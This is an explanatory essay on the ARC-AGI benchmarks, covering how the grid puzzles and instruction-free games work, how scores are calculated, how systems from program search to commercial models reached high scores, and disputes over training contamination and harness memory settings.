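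ARC's first two versions have this weakness. Each hidden puzzle has its own rule, but the hidden puzzles share their format and many of their basic ideas with the public ones. The ARC Prize Foundation explains in *ARC-AGI-3* how a developer could take advantage of this:

1. A model invents new puzzles of the same type.
2. It solves them, and software checks the solutions.
3. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and the cycle begins again.

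This method can produce millions of puzzles with new rules, whereas Moffitt's ARC-GEN software generates new examples of puzzles whose rules are already known. With enough of these new puzzles, most secret puzzles will closely resemble one in the training data, and the model will have little left to work out during the test.

An invented example shows how quickly random puzzles can cover the possible combinations of rules. Suppose every puzzle applies two different rules in succession, chosen from a stock of fifty. There are 2,450 possible sequences, so a million random puzzles would include each about 400 times. A secret puzzle with a grid that no one has ever seen would still use a familiar sequence, unless it included a rule from outside the stock. Real ARC puzzles are less regular, because people designed them by hand to differ from one another, but they draw on a limited number of basic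 ideas.

At least one team, the 2025 ARC Prize competition winner NVARC, has openly used generated puzzles, and relied on them heavily, according to Chollet and colleagues. The evidence for commercial models is indirect and consists mainly of Gemini 3's unprompted use of ARC's colour code. This is unlikely to be luck, since even a guesser who knew ARC's ten colours would match both digits to the right colours only once in ninety tries.

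But Gemini 3 could have learned the code from published puzzles, discussions of ARC or other people's software, without practising on millions of generated puzzles. A model that never mentioned a colour might also know the puzzles just as well, so the absence of such mentions doesn't show that the puzzles are unfamiliar to it. ARC Prize believes that developers' training data now cover its first two tests densely enough to help models, but it could not tell whether this was deliberate, and Chollet and colleagues could not say how large the effect was.

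A model that learns from generated puzzles must still adapt to secret ones that differ somewhat from them, and Chollet and colleagues count this as real progress over systems that could only repeat what they had stored. But the same score could come from a lot of adaptation and little practice, or the reverse.

One way to remove the uncertainty is to test a system that has had no prior training. CompressARC, a program by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, starts with a very small neural network whose 76,000 values are random. It trains this network on a single puzzle, using only the worked examples and the test grid, then starts over for the next one. It solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles in the first version of ARC, and none of that success can come from earlier practice by the network. However, its developers knew what ARC puzzles look like when they designed it, so the result is stronger evidence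 of system-centric generalisation than of developer-aware generalisation. The method also cannot be used to test commercial language models, because their abilities depend on prior training.

### Comparing tasks by program length

To say that a task is of a new kind, evaluators need some measure of how alike two tasks are. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 faced this problem when they replaced the grid puzzles with small games, called environments, that come without instructions. They wanted each environment to differ from existing video games and from all the others in the set.

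As a practical test, they compared the lengths of computer programs. Take a program that solves environment A, another that solves environment B, and a single program that solves both. The designers regard the two environments as probably too alike if the joint program is at least 50% shorter than the separate programs put together:

$$L_{AB} \le \frac{L_A + L_B}{2}$$

Here L is the length of a program. The reasoning is the same as in Chollet's relative complexity. If two tasks have much in common, the joint program has to include the common part only once.

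In the following invented cases, each of two environments takes 300 lines to solve, so the separate programs total 600 lines. The joint program contains the shared lines plus the lines specific to each environment.

| Lines in common | Joint program | Saving | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 540 lines | 10% | Distinct |
| 180 | 420 lines | 30% | Distinct |
| 300 | 300 lines | 50% | Too alike |

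The threshold is lenient. In the middle case, someone who had already solved A would have 180 of the 300 lines needed for B. That leaves only 40% of the second solution to find, yet the pair counts as distinct. If every program were as short as possible, the saving could never exceed 50%. A joint program that solves both environments could replace either separate program, so it cannot be shorter than the longer of the two. The saving would reach 50% only if one program solved both environments without any extra lines.

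Real programs are longer than necessary, so the test rejects more pairs in practice. Suppose programmers write 500 lines for one environment and 700 for another, then find a general method that solves both in 550. That is 54% shorter than the combined 1,200 lines, so the designers would treat the pair as too alike. The pair would pass if nobody found the general method, so the outcome depends partly on how hard someone looks for one.

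The test compares environments with one another, so it guards against a set in which solving one game reveals how to solve the next. It cannot show that an environment is new to a particular model, because that would require comparing the environment with everything in the model's training data, including every game described there. Even comparing the 135 environments of ARC-AGI-3 with one another would involve 9,045 pairs.

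### Hidden tasks unlike the public ones

The foundation also concluded from its experience with the puzzles that hidden tasks should differ in kind from the public examples. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one, while ARC-AGI-3 has only 25 public environments, against 55 semi-private and 55 fully private ones. The public environments are easier and are meant to demonstrate the format. The hidden ones use a wider range of game rules, few of which appear in the public games, so a developer who prepares for those games is prepared for only part of the test.

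This makes public scores nearly worthless as evidence. To show this, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on all 25 public environments by replaying recorded human moves. The foundation calls preparation for particular environments task-specific overfitting, and it never puts public-set scores on its official leaderboard. Domain-specific overfitting is its term for preparation for the whole type of game, either by training on generated lookalikes or by writing strategies into a harness. It tries to reduce the effect of this on scores too, by testing models without a harness and giving them all the same short prompt.

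The foundation can enforce these rules only for what it can observe. It accesses a commercial model through the developer's service, which it describes as a black box, so the developer could have trained the model on thousands of similar games without the foundation knowing. People who come to the foundation's testing centre can't practise beforehand because they don't know what they will be playing.

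This kind of novelty also decreases over time. ARC-AGI-3's grid size, number of colours and available actions have been public since its release, so later models may have been trained on the format even if every hidden game is new to them. Chollet and colleagues accept that designers will have to keep inventing new kinds of test. In December 2024 Chollet made this a criterion for AGI, saying it will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

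## What have the ARC grid puzzles shown?

AI systems now solve nearly all of ARC's grid puzzles, including a second set designed to be harder. The best commercial models solved about 3% of that set in May 2025, and by November 2026 the best one solved 95.8%. How much these scores show about general intelligence depends on how the systems achieved them and whether a system that gives the correct answer has also found the intended rule.

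### One puzzle, step by step

An ARC puzzle consists of several pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, a hidden rule turns the first grid (the input) into the second (the output). The solver has to work out the rule from these examples and produce the output for a new input. Grids have at most 30 rows and 30 columns and use up to ten colours. The solver gets two attempts, and an answer counts only if every cell is correct.

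*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) uses a puzzle from the first version as an example. The puzzle has three-by-three grids. Each input row contains one grey cell, and that cell's position determines the colour of the whole row in the output. The grids below illustrate the rule, with colours chosen for this example.

| | Grey cell in the top, middle and bottom rows | Colours of the three output rows |
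|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | right, middle, left | green, yellow, red |
| Example 2 | right, right, right | green, green, green |
| Example 3 | left, middle, left | red, yellow, red |
| New input | right, left, middle | ? |

After the first example, a solver might think that the top row always turns green, the middle row yellow and the bottom row red. The second example rules this out, because all three rows turn green. Its grey cells are all on the right, which suggests that the colour depends on the grey cell's position, and the third example fits this. A row turns green if its grey cell is on the right, yellow if it is in the middle and red if it is on the left, so the answer is green, red, yellow.

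A few examples can't fully determine a rule. RE-ARC, a program that generates extra examples for ARC puzzles, extends this puzzle to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions and colouring the row according to the region that contains the odd cell. That rule also fits every original example, but someone who had seen only grids three cells wide would have no reason to choose it. A correct answer therefore shows only that the solver's rule gives the same result as the designer's on the test grid, and the two rules might still differ on other grids.

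### The second version and the human tests

ARC-AGI-1, the version Chollet published in 2019, had 800 public puzzles and 100 private ones. ARC Prize added 100 semi-private puzzles in mid-2024. The designers tested the private puzzles on only two people, who scored 97% and 98% and between them solved every puzzle.

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) lists several other weaknesses of the first version. Over four years of contests, entrants received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private puzzles. Each score revealed very little, but entrants could slowly learn what the hidden puzzles were like by changing a program and seeing whether its score rose or fell. Many puzzles were also so simple that a computer could solve them by trying one possible rule after another.

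ARC-AGI-2, which came out in March 2025, kept the format but used larger grids with more objects and more ideas per puzzle. Its designers concentrated on puzzles that combine familiar ideas in new ways:

- Several rules apply at once. In one puzzle, the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit them into holes of the same shape.
- Each step depends on the last, as when the position of one object determines where the next one goes.
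- The context changes the rule. For example, shapes may stack on the left or the right depending on the colour of their outline.
- The puzzle defines its own symbols. In one case, coloured rectangles with holes show which colour to give to shapes with the same number of holes.

The human test was much larger this time. The designers paid 407 members of the public to try candidate puzzles in 90-minute sessions, with an extra $5 for each one solved. The median attempt took 2.3 minutes. Participants' performance had no clear relationship to their occupation, mathematical background or experience of programming or puzzles, which supports the designers' claim that the puzzles do not require specialised knowledge.

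The designers kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved, but a typical person would not necessarily score 100%. People solved 66% of the grids they attempted, although this may understate their ability. The designers counted a puzzle as attempted if somebody looked at it for more than five seconds, and people paid for each solution had a reason to skip the hard ones.

### Program search and test-time training

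The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, scored 20% on ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles by program search. This method starts with a stock of simple operations, such as rotating a grid, cropping it or changing a colour. The computer combines them in many different sequences, runs each sequence as a program on the example inputs, and keeps the programs that produce the right outputs. With 100 operations, there are 100 million possible sequences of four, too many for a person to try but feasible for a computer.

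No other entry did better, but the entries solved different puzzles and together solved 49% of the private set. Most of the successful entries used some form of this search. Chollet and his co-designers concluded that about half of the test might reward computing power more than reasoning. They designed the second version to resist such methods, and apparently succeeded. The 2020 winner scored 17.0% on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 but only 1.6% on those of ARC-AGI-2.

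Progress was slow for the next few years. Developers scaled up their basic language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, but the best score on ARC-AGI-1 was only about 34%. In the 2024 contest, a team called the ARChitects reached 53.5%. Another team, MindsAI, reached 55.5% but did not publish its code, so it was not eligible for a prize.

Both teams used forms of test-time adaptation, in which a system changes its approach in response to the puzzle in front of it. The ARChitects used test-time training. A language model normally has fixed values once its developers have finished training it, but with test-time training those values change again during the test. The method usually works along these lines:

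1. The software takes the worked examples from a new puzzle and makes more of them by rotating the grids, mirroring them or swapping colours. If it gives every grid in the grey-cell puzzle a quarter turn, for instance, the colours fill columns instead of rows.
2. It trains the model briefly on these examples, adjusting the model's values until it predicts the outputs better.
3. The adjusted model answers the test question, often in several rotated or recoloured versions.
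4. The software reverses those changes and chooses the answer that the different versions support best.

Training a system on a new task before it answers comes closer to Chollet's idea of acquiring a skill than ordinary use of a language model does. But the ARChitects' model had already learned a great deal before the contest, so its score combines that earlier learning with what it gained from the examples.

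OpenAI's reasoning model o3 overtook the contest entries in December 2024. A preview version scored 76% on the 100 semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated $200 per puzzle, and 88% at an estimated $20,000 per puzzle. The cheaper version that OpenAI later released scored 53% at its medium setting. Beger and colleagues note that OpenAI had reportedly trained o3 on ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles.

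Little of this ability carried over to ARC-AGI-2, which has harder puzzles in the same format. In May 2025 the released version of o3 scored 3.0%, equivalent to about four of 120 puzzles. The ARChitects' program scored 2.5%. The designers do not treat scores below 5% as meaningful, since a system can solve a few puzzles by chance or with crude rules of thumb.

### Refinement loops and the rise to 95.8%

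Scores on ARC-AGI-2 stayed low for less than a year. The table's 2025 figures come from the ARC-AGI-2 paper and ARC Prize (2025), and its 2026 figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3, medium setting | 3.0% | Not listed |
| November 2025 | NVARC, contest winner | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
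| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | 54% | $31 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | Not listed |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | Not listed |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | Not listed |

ARC Prize called 2025 the year of the refinement loop, a procedure that improves a candidate solution again and again in response to feedback. One common version works as follows:

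1. A language model studies the examples and proposes many possible rules, written as computer programs or as instructions in English.
2. The system applies each rule to the example inputs and compares the results with the correct outputs.
3. The model receives the best candidates and their mistakes, and writes improved versions.
4. The cycle continues until a rule reproduces every example. The system then applies that rule to the test grid.

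ARC puzzles suit this procedure because a system can check whether its rule fits the examples without seeing the answer to the test. A rule that fits every example may still fail on the test grid, but the check eliminates many wrong rules. Many tasks outside the laboratory have no such check.

The company Poetiq built such a loop around Gemini 3 Pro, raising the model's score by 23 percentage points and the cost per puzzle about 38-fold. Chollet and colleagues also describe test-time training as a refinement loop, one that revises the values in a neural network instead of a written program. They see a similar process in the reasoning of commercial models, which often propose a rule, find a fault in it and try again. Gemini 3 Pro solved one puzzle with 96 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one), while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version set to reason for longer, used 138,000 on the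 same puzzle. The extra reasoning was unnecessary there, but on harder puzzles it gives a model more chances to notice its mistakes.

By July 2026 commercial models were scoring above 90% on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-5.6 was one of them, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% at its highest reasoning setting and 88.3% at the next one down. The first version of the test had become almost useless for comparing the leading models, since ten of the entries ARC Prize lists between June and November 2026 have the same score on it, 98.5%.

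It is harder to tell how efficient the newest models are. Efficiency is central to Chollet's definition, so ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost, leaving out any system that cost $10,000 or more to run. The preview of o3 at its expensive setting would have exceeded that limit on a single puzzle. But dollars are a poor measure of the knowledge and experience that Chollet's formula counts. The cost of running a system may fall because of cheaper chips or better software, and it excludes what the developer spent on training.

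The models also score higher than the people in the designers' tests, whose success rate was 66%. The comparison is rough, because many of those people were new to the puzzles and had little time, while the models had very probably learned from ARC material during training. It still shows that these puzzles no longer meet the designers' requirement of being easy for people but hard for AI.

### Solvers built only for ARC

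Some systems with respectable scores were built only for ARC puzzles. NVARC, the winner of the 2025 contest, combines an improved version of the ARChitects' model with parts based on a much smaller network. Contest rules allowed it four graphics processors, no internet connection and 12 hours for 240 puzzles, an average of three minutes each. It scored 24.0%, eight times o3's score from May 2025.

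The small network behind some of those parts is the Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau. It has only 7 million adjustable values and no prior training on general text. It starts with the question, a first guess at the answer, and internal notes stored as lists of numbers. It updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats this process up to 16 times. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

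*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes AlexNot, a program that uses no neural network. It searches for short rules that account for the examples. It keeps several candidate rules, changes them at random, and favours those that describe the grids most compactly. Hand-written pattern detectors, based on the Core Knowledge that ARC assumes, guide the search towards promising candidates. AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 puzzles in ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation set (13.33%), with 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle. That is more than 5,000 times cheaper than NVARC.

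AlexNot's developers could study those public puzzles in advance, but AlexNot and NVARC combined also scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, which uses semi-private puzzles. NVARC's 24.0% comes from the private set, so the difference between the two scores is not an exact measure of how much AlexNot added.

These solvers weaken the case for treating an ARC score as evidence of general intelligence. If a program that can only transform coloured grids can score 24%, a score of 24% is no evidence that a system can do anything else. The same reasoning does not necessarily apply to a score of 95.8%, since none of these narrow solvers came close to it. But their developers had tiny budgets, and nothing in the test would prevent a better-funded narrow system from scoring much higher. People know that GPT-6.2 can do many things besides ARC puzzles because they have seen it do them, not because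 of its ARC score.

Case and Danger argue that their method is somewhat general. A separate variant, AlexNot-ODE, recovers known equations from noisy measurements in physics, biology and business. This suggests the underlying ideas have wider uses, but people had to adapt the program to the new field. AlphaZero similarly used one learning method but a separate copy for each game.

ARC's designers reasonably reply that they never meant a high score to prove general intelligence. Case and Danger agree, describing the test as a detector for the "bare minimum" of fluid intelligence. Chollet and colleagues also welcome small solvers as progress, and gave the Tiny Recursive Model the top paper prize in 2025. They thought the remaining gap in accuracy on these puzzles was mostly an engineering problem, while solving them efficiently still required new scientific ideas. This is why the contest's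 $700,000 grand prize, which nobody won in 2025, requires 85% accuracy on limited hardware.

Low scores on ARC-AGI-2 were useful evidence that the systems of 2025 lacked an ability most people have, but a system that scores well may still lack others. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions.

### Does a correct answer mean that the solver found the rule?

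A correct grid may overstate how well a model understood the puzzle. In earlier experiments with ConceptARC, a set of puzzles similar to ARC's, Beger, Mitchell and other researchers found that models reached some correct answers through unintended shortcuts. Models also sometimes found a plausible rule but applied it incorrectly, so a model could produce a wrong grid despite some understanding.

For PotARCin, published in September 2026, Beger and colleagues asked whether a model that can solve a puzzle can also use its rule in other ways. The name alludes to "Potemkin understanding", a term for correct answers that give a false impression of understanding. The researchers used the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and set five tests for each:

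| Test | What the model must do | In the grey-cell puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Write a program that carries out the rule | Write code that colours each row according to its grey cell |
| Classification | Judge whether each of five new pairs follows the rule | Reject a pair in which one row has the wrong colour |
| Constrained generation | Invent a new pair that follows the rule | Place three grey cells and colour the rows to match |
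| Editing | Repair a faulty pair without changing it too much | Correct the wrongly coloured row |
| Inversion | Work backwards from an output to a possible input | Given green, red and yellow rows, place the grey cells |

Software generated new examples for each puzzle and checked the answers. Some of the faulty pairs contained mistakes that people had made on the same puzzles, and these were generally the hardest for models to detect.

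The five models in the study produced the correct output grid for 63% to 89% of the puzzles, but passed all five additional tests for only 21% to 58%. The ranking also changed. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest score on the usual task, at 63.4%, but passed all five tests on 38.6% of the puzzles, while MiniMax M2.5 scored 72.9% and passed all five on only 20.6%.

Part of this drop is simple arithmetic, since a model with a 90% chance of passing each of five unrelated tests would pass all five only 59% of the time. Beger and colleagues therefore compared giving GPT-5.4 five different tests once each with giving it one test five times, using 20 puzzles on which it had already passed everything. The five different tests exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for the repeated test. This small difference almost disappears (15.0% against 14.4%) if constrained generation is left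 out. Most of these failures therefore seem to come from general unreliability, which a tester could also find by asking the same kind of question repeatedly.

The researchers also report that models often contradict rules they have correctly written down. When a model's program worked on the puzzle's original examples but the model answered another test incorrectly, the program gave the same wrong answer only 21.1% of the time. Low agreement is expected, because a program that matched the designer's rule in every case would never give a wrong answer. The cases where the two agreed may be more interesting, because the model seems to have followed a rule of its own that fits the original examples but differs from the intended one. Each test also took place in a new conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again without seeing its earlier program.

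The results were far worse on P-ARC, a set of 50 new puzzles that the team wrote by hand. No model passed all five tests on more than 8% of the puzzles. Success rates ranged from 6% to 25% for writing the program and from 29% to 71% for working backwards. Familiarity with the public puzzles may explain some of the difference between the two sets, but Beger and colleagues estimate that the new puzzles are also harder than those of ARC-AGI-1. They ran most models at low reasoning settings, and all five models are older than those now at the top of ARC Prize's table.

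A comparison with people would help judge these failures, but the team did not formally study how people perform on the additional tests. It checked only that at least one member other than the puzzle's author could produce the correct output for each new puzzle. Many people who could colour the rows of the grey-cell puzzle correctly could not write a program to do it, so failing the definition test is weak evidence that a solver has not understood the rule. Accepting a pair that plainly breaks the rule is stronger evidence.

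## What have games without instructions shown?

A player who misunderstands the rules of a game with several levels usually gets stuck eventually, whereas a solver can complete a grid puzzle with the wrong rule and never discover the mistake. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize (2026) launched on 25 March, consists of 135 games with several levels and gives the player neither the rules nor the goal. Every leading AI model scored below 1% at launch, but by November one had scored 100%. Much of the argument about this rise concerns the harness, the software that determines what a model remembers from one move to the next.

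### How the games work

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press one of five keys, press an undo key or click on a cell, though most games use only some of these actions. After each action the player gets a new picture of the grid, or a short series of pictures if something moves. Nothing changes until the player acts again, so quick reactions give no advantage.

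Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls, while later ones combine what the player has learned. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable objects such as flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". They wanted the games to require only the Core Knowledge that Chollet listed in 2019.

*ARC-AGI-3* names four abilities that the games target:

- Exploration: the player has to act to get information, because nobody supplies it.
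- Modelling: the player turns observations into an account of the game that predicts what will happen next.
- Goal-setting: the player works out what to aim for.
- Planning and execution: the player finds a series of actions that reaches the goal, and corrects it when something unexpected happens.

The designers also had to exclude lucky wins. In a trial contest in the summer of 2025, the winning program, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58% on early versions of the games. It used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture, then tried those actions and sometimes hit on a winning combination. For the finished test, the designers had software play each level at random and map the positions it could reach. They aimed for levels that random play would win no more than once in 10,000 tries, though they allowed a higher rate on each game's first level. Random play wins the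 first level of LS20, one of the public games, once in 355 tries.

### One game, step by step

The public game CD82 has a code for a name so that players get no hints from it. The player sees a container, some paint and a pattern in the top left corner, and has to start by pressing keys. One key turns the container and another dips it in paint. The player has to notice that the container's direction determines which side gets painted, and guess that the pattern in the corner is the picture to copy. The player then has to find the right order of turns and dips.

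Eight of the 11 people who tried the game CD82 finished all six levels, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. Most of those who got past the second level finished the game, so the main difficulty seems to be understanding how it works.

Anthropic's model Opus 4.7 scored 0%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model identified the turning key by its fourth step and the painting key by its sixth. The model never combined the two facts into a method for copying the pattern.

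### How a score is calculated

The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number that people needed. Actions stand in for experience in Chollet's sense, since a player who finds the solution in fewer actions has learned from less experience. Reasoning between moves and running code that doesn't change the game don't count as actions.

If people needed *h* actions for a level and the system needed *a*, the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* amount to

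$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

With a human baseline of 10 actions, a system that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Without the square, 20 actions would still earn 50%, which the designers considered too generous to trial and error. The cap limits what a system can gain from finding a shortcut. (The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* squares the ratio after capping it, which would allow 132%, but the accompanying text also gives 115% as the maximum.)

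The 1% case is mostly theoretical. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, so any level a model completes earns at least 4%.

Later levels count for more, with each level's number as its weight. In this invented example, a system finishes four of five levels.

| Level | Human baseline | System's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
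|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | 115% (capped) | 3 | 3.45 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 25% | 4 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0% | 5 | 0.00 |

The total is 5.95 out of 15, so the system scores 39.7% for the game. A second cap prevents fast play on early levels from making up for unfinished ones. With four of five levels complete, the score could not exceed 10/15, or 66.7%. The overall score is the average over all games.

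These weights make low scores easy to misread. If a system played as efficiently as people, it would score 4.8% for finishing only the first level of every six-level game and 29% for finishing the first three. A score below 1% means a model usually failed the first level or needed far more actions than people did.

Descriptions of the human baseline differ because ARC Prize changed it. At launch, as The Decoder reported, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, and the score for each level was capped at 100%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates the change to 14 April. Since then, the baseline has been the median of the players who finished the level (the slower of the middle two if an even number finished), and the cap has been 115%.

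ARC Prize gave two reasons. On at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make the lowest action count impossible to reach, so the old baseline partly rewarded luck. A player could also beat the baseline easily on every level but one and still score below 100%.

The change had little effect. Where only two or three people had finished a level, both rules selected the same player. Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.25% to 0.50%, passing Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's, but every model tested at launch still scored below 1%.

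### How well people played

ARC Prize paid members of the public $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session at a testing centre in San Francisco, plus $5 for each game they finished. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that 486 participants made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, though ARC Prize's post on the human tests gives the number of participants as 458. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes. A game qualified only if at least two people had finished it on their first encounter.

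ARC Prize's statement that people can solve 100% of the games follows from this selection rule and does not mean that a typical person can solve them all. In ARC Prize's records for the 25 public games, people finished the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten players finished R11L, but only two of 14 finished BP35. Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate from the same records that the average tester would score 48% (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, OpenAI, 2026).

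In *momom2's shortform*, a pseudonymous reader of the technical report called the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers had chosen their measure to get the result they wanted. The objection to the 100% is fair, because it is the share of games that somebody could finish, while the AI figure measures efficiency. But the different measures don't account for the whole gap. If OpenAI's estimate is about right, ordinary people scored 48% on the public games under the formula used for AI, far above the March models.

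ARC Prize says that people and models had the same information. Both received a list of the available actions and a short prompt that begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win". Neither group was told that the test came from ARC Prize.

The conditions still differed in other ways. People saw colours on a screen, while models received the grid as text. OpenAI points out that nobody tells the models how the scoring works, so they have no particular reason to save actions. People's bonuses depended only on finishing, but some restarted levels they had already solved to do them more efficiently. Memory later proved to be the most important difference. People remember what they were thinking a minute ago, but the official test discarded the models' private reasoning after every move.

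### How the early models failed

In May 2026 ARC Prize published an analysis of 160 replays of games played by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.43%, and Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.18%. Its staff wrote a winning strategy for each public game, used AI coding tools to compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

The most common failure, as in CD82, was that a model saw what an action did but could not work out how to use it. In another game, CN04, Opus 4.7 worked out that it should turn a shape and then place it. But it then pursued the wrong goal, trying to make whole shapes overlap, and mistook changes in the top row for progress.

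Models also confused the games with ones they knew from training, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. GPT-5.5 treated LS20, a game about combining keys, as a version of Breakout, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball. It then wasted actions testing what would have worked in Breakout. Chollet's formula makes almost no deduction for irrelevant knowledge, but such knowledge hurt performance here.

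A third failure was winning a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of KA59 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that clicking teleported its character. The level was forgiving enough for this to work. The second level required the player to push objects and match shapes, and the model kept its mistaken theory and never recovered. A test with a single grid puzzle would have counted the first success without revealing the misunderstanding.

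The two models went wrong in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to settle early on a wrong theory and act on it with confidence. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but did not stick to it. In AR25, where objects move as mirror images, it named the mirror effect but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. This comparison needs some caution because GPT-5.5 did not reveal its reasoning in the official test, so ARC Prize had to study it in a separate run that asked for more explanation.

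### The dispute over memory

The harness may have caused some of this drifting. Bigio and Sanders found two problems with it when they examined the attempts of GPT-5.6 Sol, the version that had scored 7.8%. First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but it had to work out the game afresh every turn. Second, once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part. A picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold about forty pictures.

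OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. The first, retained reasoning, keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. The second, compaction, summarises the older part of a long conversation instead of deleting it. The model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. In one game where no leading model had got beyond the first level, it finished all six levels.

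ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. At the launch, Chollet had argued that a general intelligence should be able to face any new task without special help, since ordinary people can. This is a good argument against software that contains strategies for the games, but it applies less well to OpenAI's two settings, which contain no information about the games and are just as useful in any other long task.

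In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes that it chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features, which in this case meant retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
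|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. With reasoning off, there should be little private reasoning to keep, so better handling of the long record probably explains much of the gain. Oddly, Astra did worse in the Standard harness with low reasoning effort than with none. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so chance may have played a part, and the small differences in the right-hand column mean very little.

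Many press reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects the outlet's earlier coverage on this point. With the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement for models released two months apart.

### Which harness better measures the system?

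ARC Prize now reports both results because they measure different things. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, so a difference in scores cannot come from one company having better memory software. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that interface. The Provider Adapter harness shows how well a model plays with the features its developer designed for it, which is closer to what customers use.

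The Provider Adapter is better for comparing a system with people, while the Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. Human players did not have to write down everything worth remembering before each move, and they would surely have done worse if they had forgotten everything else. A low score in the Standard harness may come from slow learning or poor note-taking, and the score does not show which.

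The reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves is hidden even from ARC Prize, so only the developer can check what the model carried over from one move to the next.

### Harnesses built for the games

Memory settings differ greatly from a harness that people have designed with the games in mind. ARC Prize's main evidence against such harnesses is the trial with Duke University, in which Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another. According to the technical report, the builders worked on LS20, FT09 and VC33 and could not see the other public games at the time. The 97.1% came from a variant of TR87 and the 0% from BP35, neither of which is among those three. The Decoder, however, described the game with the 97.1% score as known to the builders and the other as unfamiliar.

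If the builders had not seen TR87, their harness worked on one new game and failed on another, BP35. BP35 is one of the hardest public games for people: only two of 14 players finished it, compared with six of 12 for TR87. The result still shows that a harness can greatly improve a model's performance on one game and not help on another, but it is weaker evidence than it first seemed that the high score came from the builders' knowledge of the game.

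The Duke harness lets the model write code to search the record of its past moves, which is a general technique. The Duck, the Tufa Labs program that won the first milestone prize in ARC Prize's 2026 contest, similarly has a fairly small open model play each game by writing and running code. ARC Prize (2026) reports that the team found hand-made tools reduced performance, and that the gains came from better models and from showing the model images. This suggests that a harness can work well without much built-in knowledge of the games.

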